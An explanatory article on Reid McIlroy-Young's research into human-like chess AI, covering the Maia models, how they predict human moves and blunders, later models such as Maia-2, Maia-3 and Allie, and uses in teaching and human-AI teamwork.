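# Reid McIlroy-Young on modelling human behaviour as human-AI alignment

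## The argument for modelling how people decide

Reid McIlroy-Young is a computer scientist who works on machine-learning systems that people can learn from and collaborate with. His best-known project is Maia, a family of neural-network chess programs trained on human games to predict the next move a person will play, including mistakes. He studied mathematical physics at the University of Waterloo and computational social science at the University of Chicago, then earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of Toronto under Ashton Anderson. When he gave the talk *Bridging the Gap Between Artificial and Human Intelligence* in Chicago in February 2025, he was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, working on AI systems meant to make hiring decisions fairer.

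Maia comes from *Aligning Superhuman AI and Human Behavior* (2020), which McIlroy-Young wrote with Anderson, Jon Kleinberg of Cornell University and Siddhartha Sen of Microsoft Research. They argue that AI research has a second goal besides strong performance, to build systems whose choices resemble people's. They develop the idea in chess but mean it for other fields too, and most of the reasoning does not depend on the game.

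### Engines and ratings

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move. Stockfish, the reigning computer champion when the paper came out, searched through the possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, down to some depth, and scored the resulting positions with rules that human experts had written. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of DeepMind's AlphaZero, also searches, but it scores positions with a neural network that learned by playing against itself. Both engines are designed to find the move most likely to win.

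A rating measures a player's strength from their results. It rises after a win and falls after a loss, and beating a much stronger opponent raises it more than beating a weak one. On Lichess, the free website that supplied the paper's games, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. The average rating there was 1525 at the time of the paper, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. Ratings only compare players within one community, so a 1500 on Lichess may be stronger or weaker than a 1500 elsewhere.

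### Why copy a weaker player?

People largely give up some tasks, such as solving large systems of equations by hand, once a machine does them better. McIlroy-Young and colleagues are interested in the fields where people carry on, which they suggest might happen for three reasons. The transition may be long, with humans and algorithms sharing the work for years. Regulations may require a human to oversee important decisions. People may also enjoy the activity.

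People still play chess purely because they enjoy it. Machines were decisively better than the best humans by 2005, yet people played more than a billion games online in 2019. But no regulator requires people to supervise chess engines, so chess can't show much about work that stays with people because the law requires it. The paper offers an analogy to those fields and leaves testing it to later work.

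Where people do stay involved, a superhuman program could assist or teach them. But such programs approach problems very differently from people, which can make them opaque, hard to learn from, "or even dangerous for humans to follow". The paper doesn't spell out the danger, but chess can illustrate it. An engine might recommend giving up a knight because it has found a win that takes eight exact moves. A club player who follows the advice but finds only two of those moves could end up a knight down.

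A more everyday complaint is that it is hard to learn from engines, which model chess very well but do not model the student. In the University of Toronto's *New chess AI bridges gap between human and artificial intelligence*, Anderson points out that existing engines list every place where a player fell short of machine precision but cannot pick out what that player should work on.

Researchers normally judge an AI system against the truth, such as whether it won the game or whether the tumour was malignant. For the second goal, the authors propose judging it by fidelity, meaning how closely its output matches what people actually do, right or wrong. They note that similar questions had begun to arise in medicine, law, hiring and lending, and that the general question is hard even to state precisely.

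In imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by watching people act, the person usually performs better and the goal is for the machine to catch up. McIlroy-Young and colleagues instead want to copy people who are worse than the best available program, so that they can predict what those people will do. A strong engine can already find the good move, but a teacher or partner also needs to anticipate what the human is about to do. The researchers expect that a program able to tell when people of a given level are likely to go wrong would be a valuable guide for those people.

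### Why an equal score is not enough

A program that performs as well as a person does not necessarily behave like one. Suppose a doctor and a program each judge whether the same 100 scans show a tumour, and each gets 90 right. If they get the same ten scans wrong, they agree on every scan. If the doctor misses ten faint tumours and the program reports tumours in ten scans of healthy tissue, they disagree on 20 scans, even though their scores are identical.

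More generally, two yes-or-no decision-makers who are each right a share *a* of the time (at least half) can disagree on anything from none of the cases to 2(1 − *a*) of them. The maximum is 20% of cases at 90% accuracy and 60% at 70% accuracy. Equal accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of similar behaviour when performance is lower, which is a problem for modelling beginners. It is weaker still in chess, because a typical position offers about thirty legal moves and two players can both go wrong by playing different bad ones.

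Whether the disagreement matters depends on what the model is for. A hospital that wants a second reader would rather have one whose errors don't overlap with the doctor's. But someone who wants to predict the doctor's decisions, or to train a doctor, learns almost nothing from the fact that the model and the doctor both score 90.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues conclude that the match has to hold instance by instance. They add that a complex task is usually a sequence of judgements, and that the comparison should use the smallest recorded decision, which in chess is a single move. A game's result reduces dozens of decisions to a win, a draw or a loss, and a rating reduces many games to one number. The researchers therefore ask which move a human *will* make, whereas engine programmers usually ask which move a player *should* make.

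Asking what move a human will play is still not specific enough, because people differ. A beginner and an expert often choose different moves in the same position, so a model that predicts one move per position cannot be right about both. The paper's final question is therefore "What move will a human at this skill level play?", and the authors want a family of models, ordered by skill, to answer it. If *A*(*x*, *r*) is the share of moves by players rated *r* that the model built for skill *x* predicts correctly, they want *A* to be high overall and each model's accuracy to peak at *r* = *x* and fall on both sides. A model that predicted everybody equally well would fail the second requirement, because it would not have captured anything particular to a level.

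Programmers could already produce chess programs of different strengths by weakening a strong engine, for example by limiting how many moves ahead it can look or by stopping its training early. McIlroy-Young and his co-authors call this attenuation. Lichess used it to offer eight levels of computer opponent, each a version of Stockfish with a different depth limit and each a fair match for some group of players. McIlroy-Young and his co-authors saw no reason why weakening an engine should also make it more human. Chess players had long felt that it didn't, but apparently nobody had measured it. When the researchers did, they found that neither weakened Stockfish nor partly trained Leela specifically matched the moves of players at a given level.

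A program can apparently also predict people's moves well but fail to get their results, and the 2020 criterion covers only the moves. In *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, Marcus (2026) compared a new program, Chessbook-1, with two others, including Maia-3, a later member of the Maia family. Maia-3 scored 85 out of 100 for predicting human moves but only 56 for playing at the right strength, and it was too strong at low ratings. Marcus built Chessbook-1 and designed the grading, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

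The model also has to include people's mistakes. This part of the argument assumes that mistakes follow patterns, and Maia's results later showed that many chess mistakes do. The team's plain-language account for Microsoft Research describes how human play might instead have been a mixture of good moves and random blunders, with players rated 1100 blundering more often than players rated 1900. In that case no program could have predicted the blunders, there would have been no 1100-rated style to capture, and a coach equipped with the model could have told a student little more than to blunder less. The same assumption underlies the hope Anderson describes in the University of Toronto's article, of a chess AI that is easier to learn from because it has captured "human style, human ability, and crucially, human errors".

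### Chess as a model system

Biologists call the fruit fly a model system because it is convenient to study and they expect some of what they learn from it to apply to other animals. Computer scientists have long treated chess the same way. The 2020 paper cites "Chess as the Drosophila of AI", a 1990 essay by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues set three conditions for a domain in which to study fidelity:

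1. AI must already be superhuman at the task, so that the machine's own weakness does not limit which people it can match.
2. There must be a large record of human decisions, with the context of each decision and the action the person chose.
3. The people in the record must range widely in skill, so that researchers can check the match at many levels.

Chess engines had been superhuman for 15 years. Lichess held a record of more than a billion human games and was adding over a million a day, each with the positions, the moves and the time spent on every move. Its players ranged from complete beginners to Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, and the rating system placed each of them on a scale. The site also works hard to remove cheaters, which matters because someone who secretly consults an engine puts machine moves into the data under a human name.

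McIlroy-Young (2023) gives other reasons in the abstract for a seminar at Waterloo, which had the same title as the later Chicago talk. He says that strong chess engines can serve as oracles, so a researcher can look up how bad a mistake was. He also calls chess benign, meaning that research on it has little potential to do harm. But he mentions that the models can identify players from the way they play, and says he will discuss the ethics of modelling people, so the research is benign only in relative terms.

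These advantages also make chess unusual. The 2020 paper lists hiring among the fields where the question arises, but hiring would not easily meet the first condition. There is no agreed measure by which a program could be superhuman at choosing employees, and no way to determine afterwards who the best candidate would have been. McIlroy-Young's Chicago abstract similarly lists "pick the best job candidate" among the vaguely defined problems that are still hard for AI systems.

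### How McIlroy-Young describes the aim

The published abstracts of three talks show how McIlroy-Young has presented the work since. The abstract for his *Research talk* (2021), at the Microsoft Research Summit, gives much the same reason as the paper, that people may want to learn from AI systems or collaborate with them. It adds a reason the paper doesn't stress, that people may also have to deal with AI agents acting independently. It describes creating agents that better understand human behaviour as a "first step in aligning AI agents' behavior to that of humans".

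By the Waterloo seminar in January 2023, McIlroy-Young's concern had widened. He starts with AI systems that advise judges and recommend films, and with how difficult it has become to understand why they decide as they do. He argues that people need to be able to understand these systems, and that the systems need to understand the people they deal with. His main example is still Maia, a program that mimics human play instead of trying to win.

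According to its abstract, the 2025 Chicago talk starts with his work on language models, which he thinks struggle to interpret text in ways that people find intuitive. It then turns to chess as a way to make superhuman systems understandable enough to act "as partners or teachers". The abstract does not mention mimicry. It lists "Teach me to play chess" alongside the hiring example as a problem that remains unsolved. That is fair, even though he had by then spent years on programs that predict chess players, because predicting the student is only part of teaching.

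So the emphasis shifts from imitating people towards being useful and intelligible to them. This may partly reflect the audiences the abstracts were written for, and the 2020 paper already gave teaching and collaboration as the reasons for imitating anyone. His publications don't show a clean break. ML Anthology's *McIlroy-Young, Reid* lists two recent papers on stopping language models from changing their answers when the same material is reordered, and a 2026 paper, with Anderson's group, on imitating individual chess players from less data.

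### What "align" means in the paper

The 2023 and 2025 abstracts no longer use the word "aligning", but the term has become more prominent in the joint papers. *Maia-2* (2024), by Zhenwei Tang, McIlroy-Young and four others, is subtitled "A Unified Model for Human-AI Alignment in Chess".

The 2020 paper measures a system's alignment with people by the extent to which its observable choices match theirs, decision by decision. It refers to "rates of alignment with human behavior" and notes that strong engines align better with strong players than with weak ones. This can be called behavioural alignment. It implies nothing about what the system is trying to achieve or whether anyone can correct it, which are the concerns of value alignment, the usual sense in AI safety. For example, a program in perfect behavioural alignment with a player rated 1100 would repeat that player's mistakes and lose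 games the player wanted to win.

The first preprint was called "Aligning Superhuman AI *and* Human Behavior", and the published version has "*with*" instead of "*and*". The later wording fits the method better, since human behaviour is the fixed target and only the program changes.

None of the preprint's 19 references is about AI safety. The authors cite research on interpretability, which tries to make AI systems understandable, and say that similar issues motivate them, although they try to change what the system does rather than explain it. They also cite work on imitation learning, human error, tutoring software and the psychology of chess. Given these references, they probably used "align" in its ordinary sense of bringing two things into line, without meaning to enter the debate about AI's goals.

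## How Maia predicts human moves and mistakes

Before training anything, McIlroy-Young and colleagues checked whether a weakened engine already plays like a person. They gave engines positions that people had faced on Lichess and counted how often the engines chose the move the person had played. They used nine test sets, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, each with 10,000 games between players in that band. They left out each player's first five moves, because many people play openings from memory. They also left out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, because such moves can be close to random. About 500,000 positions per band remained.

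### Weakened engines

The test used 15 versions of Stockfish, with depth limits from 1 to 15, which matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version predicted stronger players better than weaker ones. The depth-15 version, for example, matched players rated 1900 about 5 percentage points more often than players rated 1100. The strongest versions were also the most accurate for almost every rating band, including 1100, although they play far better than people at that level. If a depth limit made Stockfish play like a weaker person, the shallow versions should have been the best at predicting weak players.

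Accuracy at predicting human moves did not rise steadily with playing strength. Search depth 1 predicted them better than depth 5, and depths 11, 13 and 15 were almost equally accurate despite large differences in playing strength.

The researchers also tested eight versions of Leela from different stages of its training. The strongest matched 46% of human moves, more than any version of Stockfish, but no version predicted players at one skill level much better than players at the others. One version matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

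The likely reason is that engines and people are weak in different ways. An engine that looks a few half-moves ahead will rarely leave its queen where the opponent can simply take it, but it will miss any threat just beyond its limit. A beginner may lose the queen in one move while following a sensible plan to attack the king. Changing the depth limit changes the engine's strength, but not in the way that people get better or worse.

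### Training Maia on human games

Maia uses the same kind of neural network as Leela, trained on human games. The network takes in a position and gives each move a probability. If it gave probability *p* to the move the person played, the penalty is −ln *p*, and training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty. The penalty is 0.69 for a move given a probability of 50% and 3.0 for one given 5%. It doesn't depend on whether the move was good, so if most players at some level would lose a queen in a certain position, the network does best by predicting that they will.

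The team trained nine networks, one per rating band, on 12 million games each. That many games is enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman play.

Maia predicts a move by running its network once and picking the most likely legal move, without looking ahead. Adding a small search of ten simulated continuations lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. A plausible explanation is that search finds problems that the player never noticed in a natural-looking move. Maia also receives the previous 12 half-moves, which raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. A much larger network improved accuracy only slightly and needed far more computing.

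The table gives the band that each program predicted best.

| Program | Best-predicted band | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |
| Leela, strongest version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |

For players rated between 1100 and 1900, every Maia model predicted human moves more accurately than every version of Leela and Stockfish. Each model's accuracy peaks near the rating band it was trained on, as the researchers intended, though the peak is usually one band too high, and two bands too high for Maia 1500.

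Skill has a fairly small effect. Maia 1900 still correctly predicts 46% of moves by players rated 1100, the worst mismatch. Any two of the Maia models compared choose the same move in 65% to 79% of positions. Most of what the networks learned seems to apply to ordinary players in general, with a smaller part specific to each level.

Like all the programs, Maia predicts bad moves less accurately than good ones, but it predicts even blunders more accurately than Leela does. Anderson, McIlroy-Young and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that when someone makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving a queen to be taken, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. Picking at random among thirty legal moves would succeed about 3% of the time, so a good share of these blunders must follow a pattern.

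### Predicting blunders

The 2020 paper also describes a separate network that predicts only whether the next move will be a blunder. To label the training data, the researchers converted Stockfish's score for each position into a chance of winning, based on how often Lichess players won from positions with that score. A move that lowers this chance by 10 percentage points or more counts as a blunder.

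Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player has a 55% chance of winning, then overlooks a fork and loses a knight, which lowers the chance to 25%. The move is a blunder because the chance fell by 30 percentage points. If a player who is already a queen ahead makes the same mistake, the chance might only drop from 97% to 94%, and the move would not count as a blunder. The same oversight can be a blunder in one game and not in another because the definition is based on how much the move reduces the player's chance of winning.

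The test set contained 9 million blunders and 9 million other moves, so random guessing would be right half the time. The network reached 67.7% accuracy from the position alone, and 71.7% when it also received information a spectator could have, such as the players' ratings, their remaining time and the engine's score. A random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached 63.0% with the same information.

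In a real game, fewer than 71.7% of the network's warnings would be correct, because most moves are not blunders. Suppose one move in ten is a blunder, and the network correctly classifies 71.7% of blunders and 71.7% of other moves. In 1,000 moves, it would catch about 72 of the 100 blunders but also wrongly flag about 255 of the 900 other moves, so only about 22% of its warnings would be correct.

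Blunders were easier to predict for groups than for individuals. For positions that had come up more than ten times, the researchers had networks predict whether over 10% of the players had blundered. The best network was right 76.9% of the time, again on a balanced test set. They suggest that grouping players reduces the noise in individual decisions. But positions mostly recur in openings and endgames, so this result is weak evidence about the middle of the game.

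The team also tried using the Maia models to predict blunders, but the specialised network did far better. One possible reason is that the move Maia rates most likely can be sound even in a position where most players go wrong.

### Why Maia can outplay the people it copies

Suppose ten players rated 1100 faced the same position. Four found the only good move, and the other six each made a different blunder. A perfect model of these players would give the good move a probability of 40% and each blunder 10%. Maia plays the most likely move, so it would play the good move every time, even though the players blundered 60% of the time. It would match only 40% of their moves, but no other choice would match more.

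Maia always plays the move it predicts is most likely, which filters out mistakes that few players make but can preserve ones that many share. If 45% of players fall for the same tempting capture and 40% find the good move, Maia will play the capture every time.

Anderson and colleagues compare Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out, and say this is why each Maia plays above the level it was trained on. The Lichess ratings of the bots that run the models only partly support this. In mid-2024, the 1100 bot had a rapid rating of 1510 and the 1500 bot had 1662, but the 1900 bot had about 1755, well below the level it was trained on. The bots' ratings in blitz, a faster form of the game, were also closer together than their training levels. The 1100 bot had a blitz rating of 1459 and the 1900 bot had 1644, which had risen only to 1686 by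 April 2026.

An 800-point difference in the training data became a difference of roughly 200 points in play. The committee effect should be smaller for stronger players, who make fewer stray mistakes. Unlike people rated 1900, Maia 1900 also doesn't calculate. Both explanations are reasonable, but the bots' ratings can't distinguish between them.

A test on chess puzzles found even less difference between the models. In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, the Lichess blogger jk_182 gave three of them 20,552 puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved if the first move was right. Maia 1100 performed at a rating of 1411, Maia 1500 at 1434 and Maia 1900 at 1435. A model can therefore be the best at predicting 1900-rated players without being able to solve the puzzles they solve. The blogger had hoped to grade a mistake by finding the weakest Maia that would avoid it, but gave up on the idea.

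### One model for every rating

The nine original networks were trained separately, so their predictions can be inconsistent from one rating level to the next. Maia 1300 might predict the right move in a position where Maia 1400 predicts a blunder and Maia 1500 predicts the right move again. *Maia-2* replaces them with one network that takes the position and both players' ratings as input. The ratings influence how the network weighs different features of the position, a design called skill-aware attention. Taking both ratings as input also lets the network learn from games between players of unequal strength, which the original training left out.

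On the original test games, Maia-2 averaged 53.25% accuracy across three broad skill groups, against 51.39% for the best single Maia model. The researchers retrained Maia-2 on the old data and estimated that 73% of the gain came from the new design and the rest from additional games. The probabilities improved more clearly, with perplexity falling from 4.67 to 4.07. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average penalty described above, and a value of 4 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely moves.

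Maia-2's predictions are also more coherent across ratings. In 27% of positions, it gives the correct move a higher probability at every step up in rating, compared with 1% for the original models. The test is strict because any dip in probability disqualifies a position, and people may not improve that smoothly either.

Maia-2 does not take the previous moves as input. The Maia-2 paper argued that the current position contains almost everything a player needs, and that any effect of earlier moves on human players was "anecdotally" small. Later work on Maia-3 found that including the previous moves was worthwhile.

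### Allie and Maia-3

Allie, a rival to Maia, treats a chess game like a text in which each move is a word. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025) started from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it on 91 million blitz games. They argue that playing like a human involves more than moves, so Allie also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. Its predicted thinking times correlate with those of human players at 0.697, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. It resigns in 86.4% of the positions where the human did and in 0.1% of those where the human played on.

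Maia-3 followed in May 2026, and *Introducing Maia-3* (Anderson, 2026) announced its open release. McIlroy-Young is not an author of the paper behind it, *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). Maia-3's network represents each of the 64 squares separately and learns which squares are relevant to one another in a given position. For instance, it can link a rook's square to the squares along its row and column, however far away they are.

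A small version of the model scored 54.0% when given only the current position and 55.4% when also given the seven previous positions. Going back 31 positions did not improve the score further. The added history improved predictions most for weaker players, probably because recent moves contain information about who is playing.

The following figures come from one test set of 884,049 blitz positions. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network.

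| Model | Move-matching accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | 355 million |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| Original Maia, nearest rating band | 51.6% | 92 million in nine networks |

The two older models are at some disadvantage here. Maia-2 learned from slower games. Monroe and colleagues list the original Maia as using no history, although the 2020 version did. If the test gave it only the current position, that alone could have lowered its score by about 3 points.

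Marcus made a newer comparison in October 2026, using 28,000 blitz positions from the previous month. Allie 2.0 matched 57.5% of the players' moves, while Maia-3 and Marcus's own program, Chessbook-1, each matched 57.3%, a statistical tie. Across all kinds of games, including very fast ones, he found Allie 2.0 about a percentage point ahead in most rating bands. Maia-3 learned only from blitz games and never from players short of time, so very fast games are hard for it to predict.

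### What the accuracy figure misses

Programs that predict human moves with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in strength. Zhang and colleagues had their programs play 7,483 games against 2,412 people. Without search, Allie performed at a rating of 2136 against opponents rated about 2500. With a search that looks at more continuations when a human would think for longer, it performed at 2528, but its move-matching accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy counts every move equally, but two or three moves may decide a game between strong players.

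The same experiment supports the committee explanation. The version of Allie without search picks its moves at random according to their probabilities, instead of always playing the most likely one. In the imaginary position with six different blunders, it would therefore blunder 60% of the time, as the players do. Against people rated about 1100, it performed at 1134, while the original Maia performed at 1251. The programs differ in other ways, so the gap may have other causes.

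A model that picks moves at random, weighted by its predicted probabilities, can predict very well but play badly. Marcus gives the example of a model that assigns the right move a 95% probability and spreads the other 5% over strange blunders. It would blunder about twice in a 40-move game and never challenge a competent opponent.

The upper limit on accuracy is also unclear. The same person may play different moves in the same position on different days, so 100% is impossible. Monroe and colleagues think that models have reached a ceiling of around 50% for weak and intermediate players, whose moves are simple but inconsistent. Marcus's test fits this view, since Allie 2.0 has about 70 times as many parameters as Maia-3 but predicts blitz moves almost no better.

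Strong players are more consistent, but predictions of their moves can still be improved. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) used Stockfish to evaluate the 16 moves that Maia-3 rated most likely and trained a small network to adjust their probabilities. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1% for blitz players rated above 3000, but hardly changed for those below 2800. Leaving out search therefore still looks right for the players Maia was built to predict, but the very best players calculate enough that a model needs search to predict them well.

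## Using the model to teach and to cooperate

Since the 2020 paper, researchers have built tools for both uses it proposed, teaching people and cooperating with them. They have tested the cooperation tools far more thoroughly than the teaching tools, though mostly with programs instead of people.

### Which mistakes to practise

Maia's predictions can be used to choose which of a student's mistakes to work on. Suppose a student rated 1500 makes two equally serious blunders, taking a poisoned pawn and leaving a rook unprotected, and Maia 1500 had given the first a probability of 35% and the second 1%. Many players at that level would take the pawn, so the student will probably be tempted again. The rook move may have been a momentary lapse with nothing to learn from it. In the University of Toronto's article, Anderson recommends working on repeated mistakes that are typical of a player's level.

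A model of a whole rating level will miss some personal habits, though, and finding those requires a model of the individual player. If this student often leaves rooks unprotected and other players rated 1500 don't, the rating-level model will give that mistake a low probability every time, so the mistake will look random.

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) built models of individual players by continuing to train Maia 1900 on the games of one player at a time. For 400 Lichess players with at least 20,000 games each, these personal models predicted moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best ordinary Maia. The researchers had expected individual differences to be too faint to help much. The advantage lasted throughout the game, so the models had not simply memorised each player's favourite openings. They were also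 more accurate at predicting players' blunders.

The researchers suggest looking for blunders that the personal model rates as more likely than the ordinary Maia does. If the ordinary model gives the rook move 1% and the personal model gives it 20%, the student probably has a habit that others at that level don't have. They argue that such a mistake should be relatively easy to fix, because similar players rarely make it. That is plausible but untested, and a habit that has lasted through 20,000 games could also be hard to break.

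The method needs a lot of data. For players with only 1,000 games, the personal models did worse than the ordinary Maia, at 49.7% against 52.7%. With 5,000 games they did better, at 55.0% against 53.2%. Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many games, which would take about 1,000 hours.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues, including McIlroy-Young, reduced the requirement to 20 games in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025). They first trained Maia-2 to tell apart a set of "prototype" players with long records, spread evenly across rating levels. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes with the most similar play and blends their numerical descriptions into a starting point. Training on the new player's games then adjusts only that description, which reduces the risk of memorising a handful of games.

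With 20 games, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. The older method needed 5,000 games for about the same gain, but the gain is only about one more correct prediction in every 55 moves. Twenty games also contain few serious mistakes. A coach would need to know which blunders this person will repeat, and a small rise in average accuracy doesn't establish that the model can predict them.

Personal models have so far added little for the strongest players. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, adapted Maia-2 to 16 champions and raised move-matching accuracy by only half a percentage point on average. They argue that this accuracy is a poor measure of style and compare the overall pattern of moves instead. By that measure, adding a search made the models more like the champions, even though accuracy fell from 45.5% to 26.3%. They caution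 that the search may partly have smoothed the data rather than captured anyone's style.

### Do people learn more with Maia?

No controlled study appears to have tested whether people learn more with Maia than with an ordinary chess engine. The claim that Maia is a better teacher therefore rests on its predictions of human moves and on the argument above.

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran the closest experiment, and Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes the results. More than 200 members of chess clubs trained on a special platform for three months. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, Poulidis's account of the platform, everyone played an engine adjusted to their level and received automatic alerts when a position contained an important opportunity. One randomly chosen group could also press a button to see the best move.

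Students with the button improved by 30%, and those without it by 64%. By the end, students were pressing it every three or four moves, even though they told the researchers they knew it would hurt their learning. The gap between the groups remained in tests weeks later. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, notes that both groups still learned more than students without access to the platform.

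Both groups had the same engine, so the experiment can't show whether a more human-like one would help. It does suggest that the timing of help matters a great deal. A model of the student might help with this by estimating the chance that the student will find the right move unaided. A tutor could then skip positions where that chance is 2% or 98% and concentrate on those where it is 40%. Nobody seems to have tried this in a controlled study.

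Some evidence also supports concentrating on mistakes. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert analysed data on 52,000 online chess players. They found that feedback on failures improved later performance and feedback on successes lowered it, yet players sought feedback far more often after successes. A program that directs players to their typical mistakes would work against that tendency.

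Researchers can also use a superhuman program to teach without modelling the student. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), four grandmasters studied ideas that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero, and their scores on related puzzles rose by 6 to 42 percentage points. The result is only suggestive, because there were just four players and the puzzles varied in difficulty, but the experiment comes closer to measuring human learning than anything published on Maia.

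### Strong programs with weak partners

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) tried to build strong programs that are skill-compatible, meaning that their actions leave a weaker partner able to carry on well.

Unlike Maia, which imitates people, these programs try to win, and they use Maia to take account of what a weaker player would do.

The researchers tested them in two team games. In the tag team, a coin toss before every move decides whether the strong or the weak member plays it, and the two can't consult. The researchers compare this to a self-driving car that may have to hand control to the driver at any moment. The other game is hand and brain, a variant that people also play. The strong member (the "brain") names a type of piece, and the weak member (the "hand") chooses a move with a piece of that type. This is more like software that shortlists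 stocks for a human investor.

In the main experiments, the weak member of both teams was Maia 1100. No people took part. The opposing team's strong member was a small version of Leela, still superhuman at a rating of roughly 3050. The researchers built three agents to compete with it:

- The tree agent is Maia with a search added, so it looks ahead through the kinds of moves that Maia expects.
- The expector agent works out the average chance of winning after each candidate move, using Leela to evaluate positions and models of the other players to predict their moves.
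- The attuned agent is a copy of Leela with further training on games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia. It doesn't consult Maia during play.

An example with invented numbers shows how the expector agent chooses a move in the tag team. Suppose the agent is choosing between a sharp attacking move and a simple one. Two coin tosses decide which opponent replies and which member of the agent's team moves next, so there are four equally likely cases.

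| Opponents' next player | Own team's next player | Chance of winning after the sharp move | Chance of winning after the simple move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 70% | 62% |
| Strong | Weak | 30% | 58% |
| Weak | Strong | 80% | 70% |
| Weak | Weak | 40% | 66% |
| Average | | 55% | 64% |

Leela would play the sharp move, which is better if strong players make all the moves that follow. The expector agent chooses the simple one because a weak partner is much less likely to ruin the resulting position. In hand and brain, the agent does a similar calculation for each type of piece, weighting the possible moves by how likely Maia is to choose them.

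The next table gives each agent's score, counting a draw as half a win. A score of 50% means the teams were evenly matched.

| Strong member | Tag team against Leela's team | Hand and brain against Leela's team | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | about 56% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | about 55% | 12.5% or less |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

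All three agents beat Leela in both team games but lost heavily to it in ordinary chess, so they can't have won by being stronger. Being weak and similar to the partner isn't enough to win either, since Maia did badly when it replaced the stronger team member.

In the tag team, the expector agent's own moves reduced its chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its Maia partner lost 3.37 points per move, while the Maia on Leela's team lost 4.21. The agent therefore gave up about 0.2 points relative to Leela on its own moves and gained about 0.8 because its partner lost less than Leela's.

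These games don't show that a weak partner adds anything. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes between helping a person do better than they would alone and forming a team that beats the AI alone. Leela would surely do better without a partner who makes half the moves. The result is most relevant where people have to stay involved and the machine has to perform as well as it can with them.

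### A test of being understood

In the 2024 paper, Hamade and his co-authors also use these games to define interpretability. They call a machine's action interpretable if and only if a weaker agent can follow it up effectively. Interpretability research more often tries to explain how a system reached its decision. The researchers point out that some chess moves may have no short explanation, whereas anyone can measure how well a partner does after a move.

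However, a player can follow up a move well without knowing why it was good. Suppose the strong member trades queens and reaches an endgame in which the weak member only has to push a pawn. The trade passes the test, yet the weak member may win easily without knowing why it was right. That may be enough for a handover, but a student would learn little from it.

When the researchers replaced Maia 1100 with a weakened Stockfish of about the same strength, the expector agent designed for Maia scored only 44%, so compatibility depends on the partner's style as well as its strength. This supports the 2020 paper's case for modelling how people actually play, but it also means that an agent designed for Maia could fail with real people if Maia differs from them in ways that affect cooperation.

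Results with models of individual players are more encouraging, though the agent's partners were still programs. The researchers paired the expector agent with personal models of 23 Lichess players, and it predicted their moves using only the generic Maia for the nearest rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it clearly beat Leela's team with 18 of the models. In a smaller test, replacing the generic Maia with the partner's own model raised the score from 57% to 68% for one player and from 53% to 66.5% for another.

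Maia seems to be a reasonable, if imperfect, substitute for people in a team. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) separately examined its moves when it shared a side with Leela. Maia showed several known human biases, such as a tendency towards captures and checks, but not the usual human reluctance to move pieces backwards.

Hamade and colleagues leave tests with human players to future work. The closest study with people used Maia itself as the partner. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 club players play hand and brain with Maia 1500, choosing their role on every turn. The players won 13 games and lost 4, but on scales from 0 to 6 they rated their trust in Maia at 3.0 and their satisfaction with it at 2.7. One player became convinced that Maia was making worse moves on purpose, and another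 suspected that it could play well but sometimes chose not to.

The study shows that human-like mistakes don't automatically make a program feel like an understandable partner. We can't conclude that Maia was worse than the alternatives, because the players didn't know how strong their teammate was and no group played with a different engine.

### Using the same predictions to exploit people

A program that can predict a partner's mistakes can also predict an opponent's. Suppose the expector agent in the earlier example could also set a trap. If the strong opponent replies, the agent's team has a 50% or 46% chance of winning, depending on who moves next. If the weak opponent replies and falls for the trap, the chance is 95% or 89%. These four chances average 70%, so the agent will set the trap rather than make the simple move that helps its partner.

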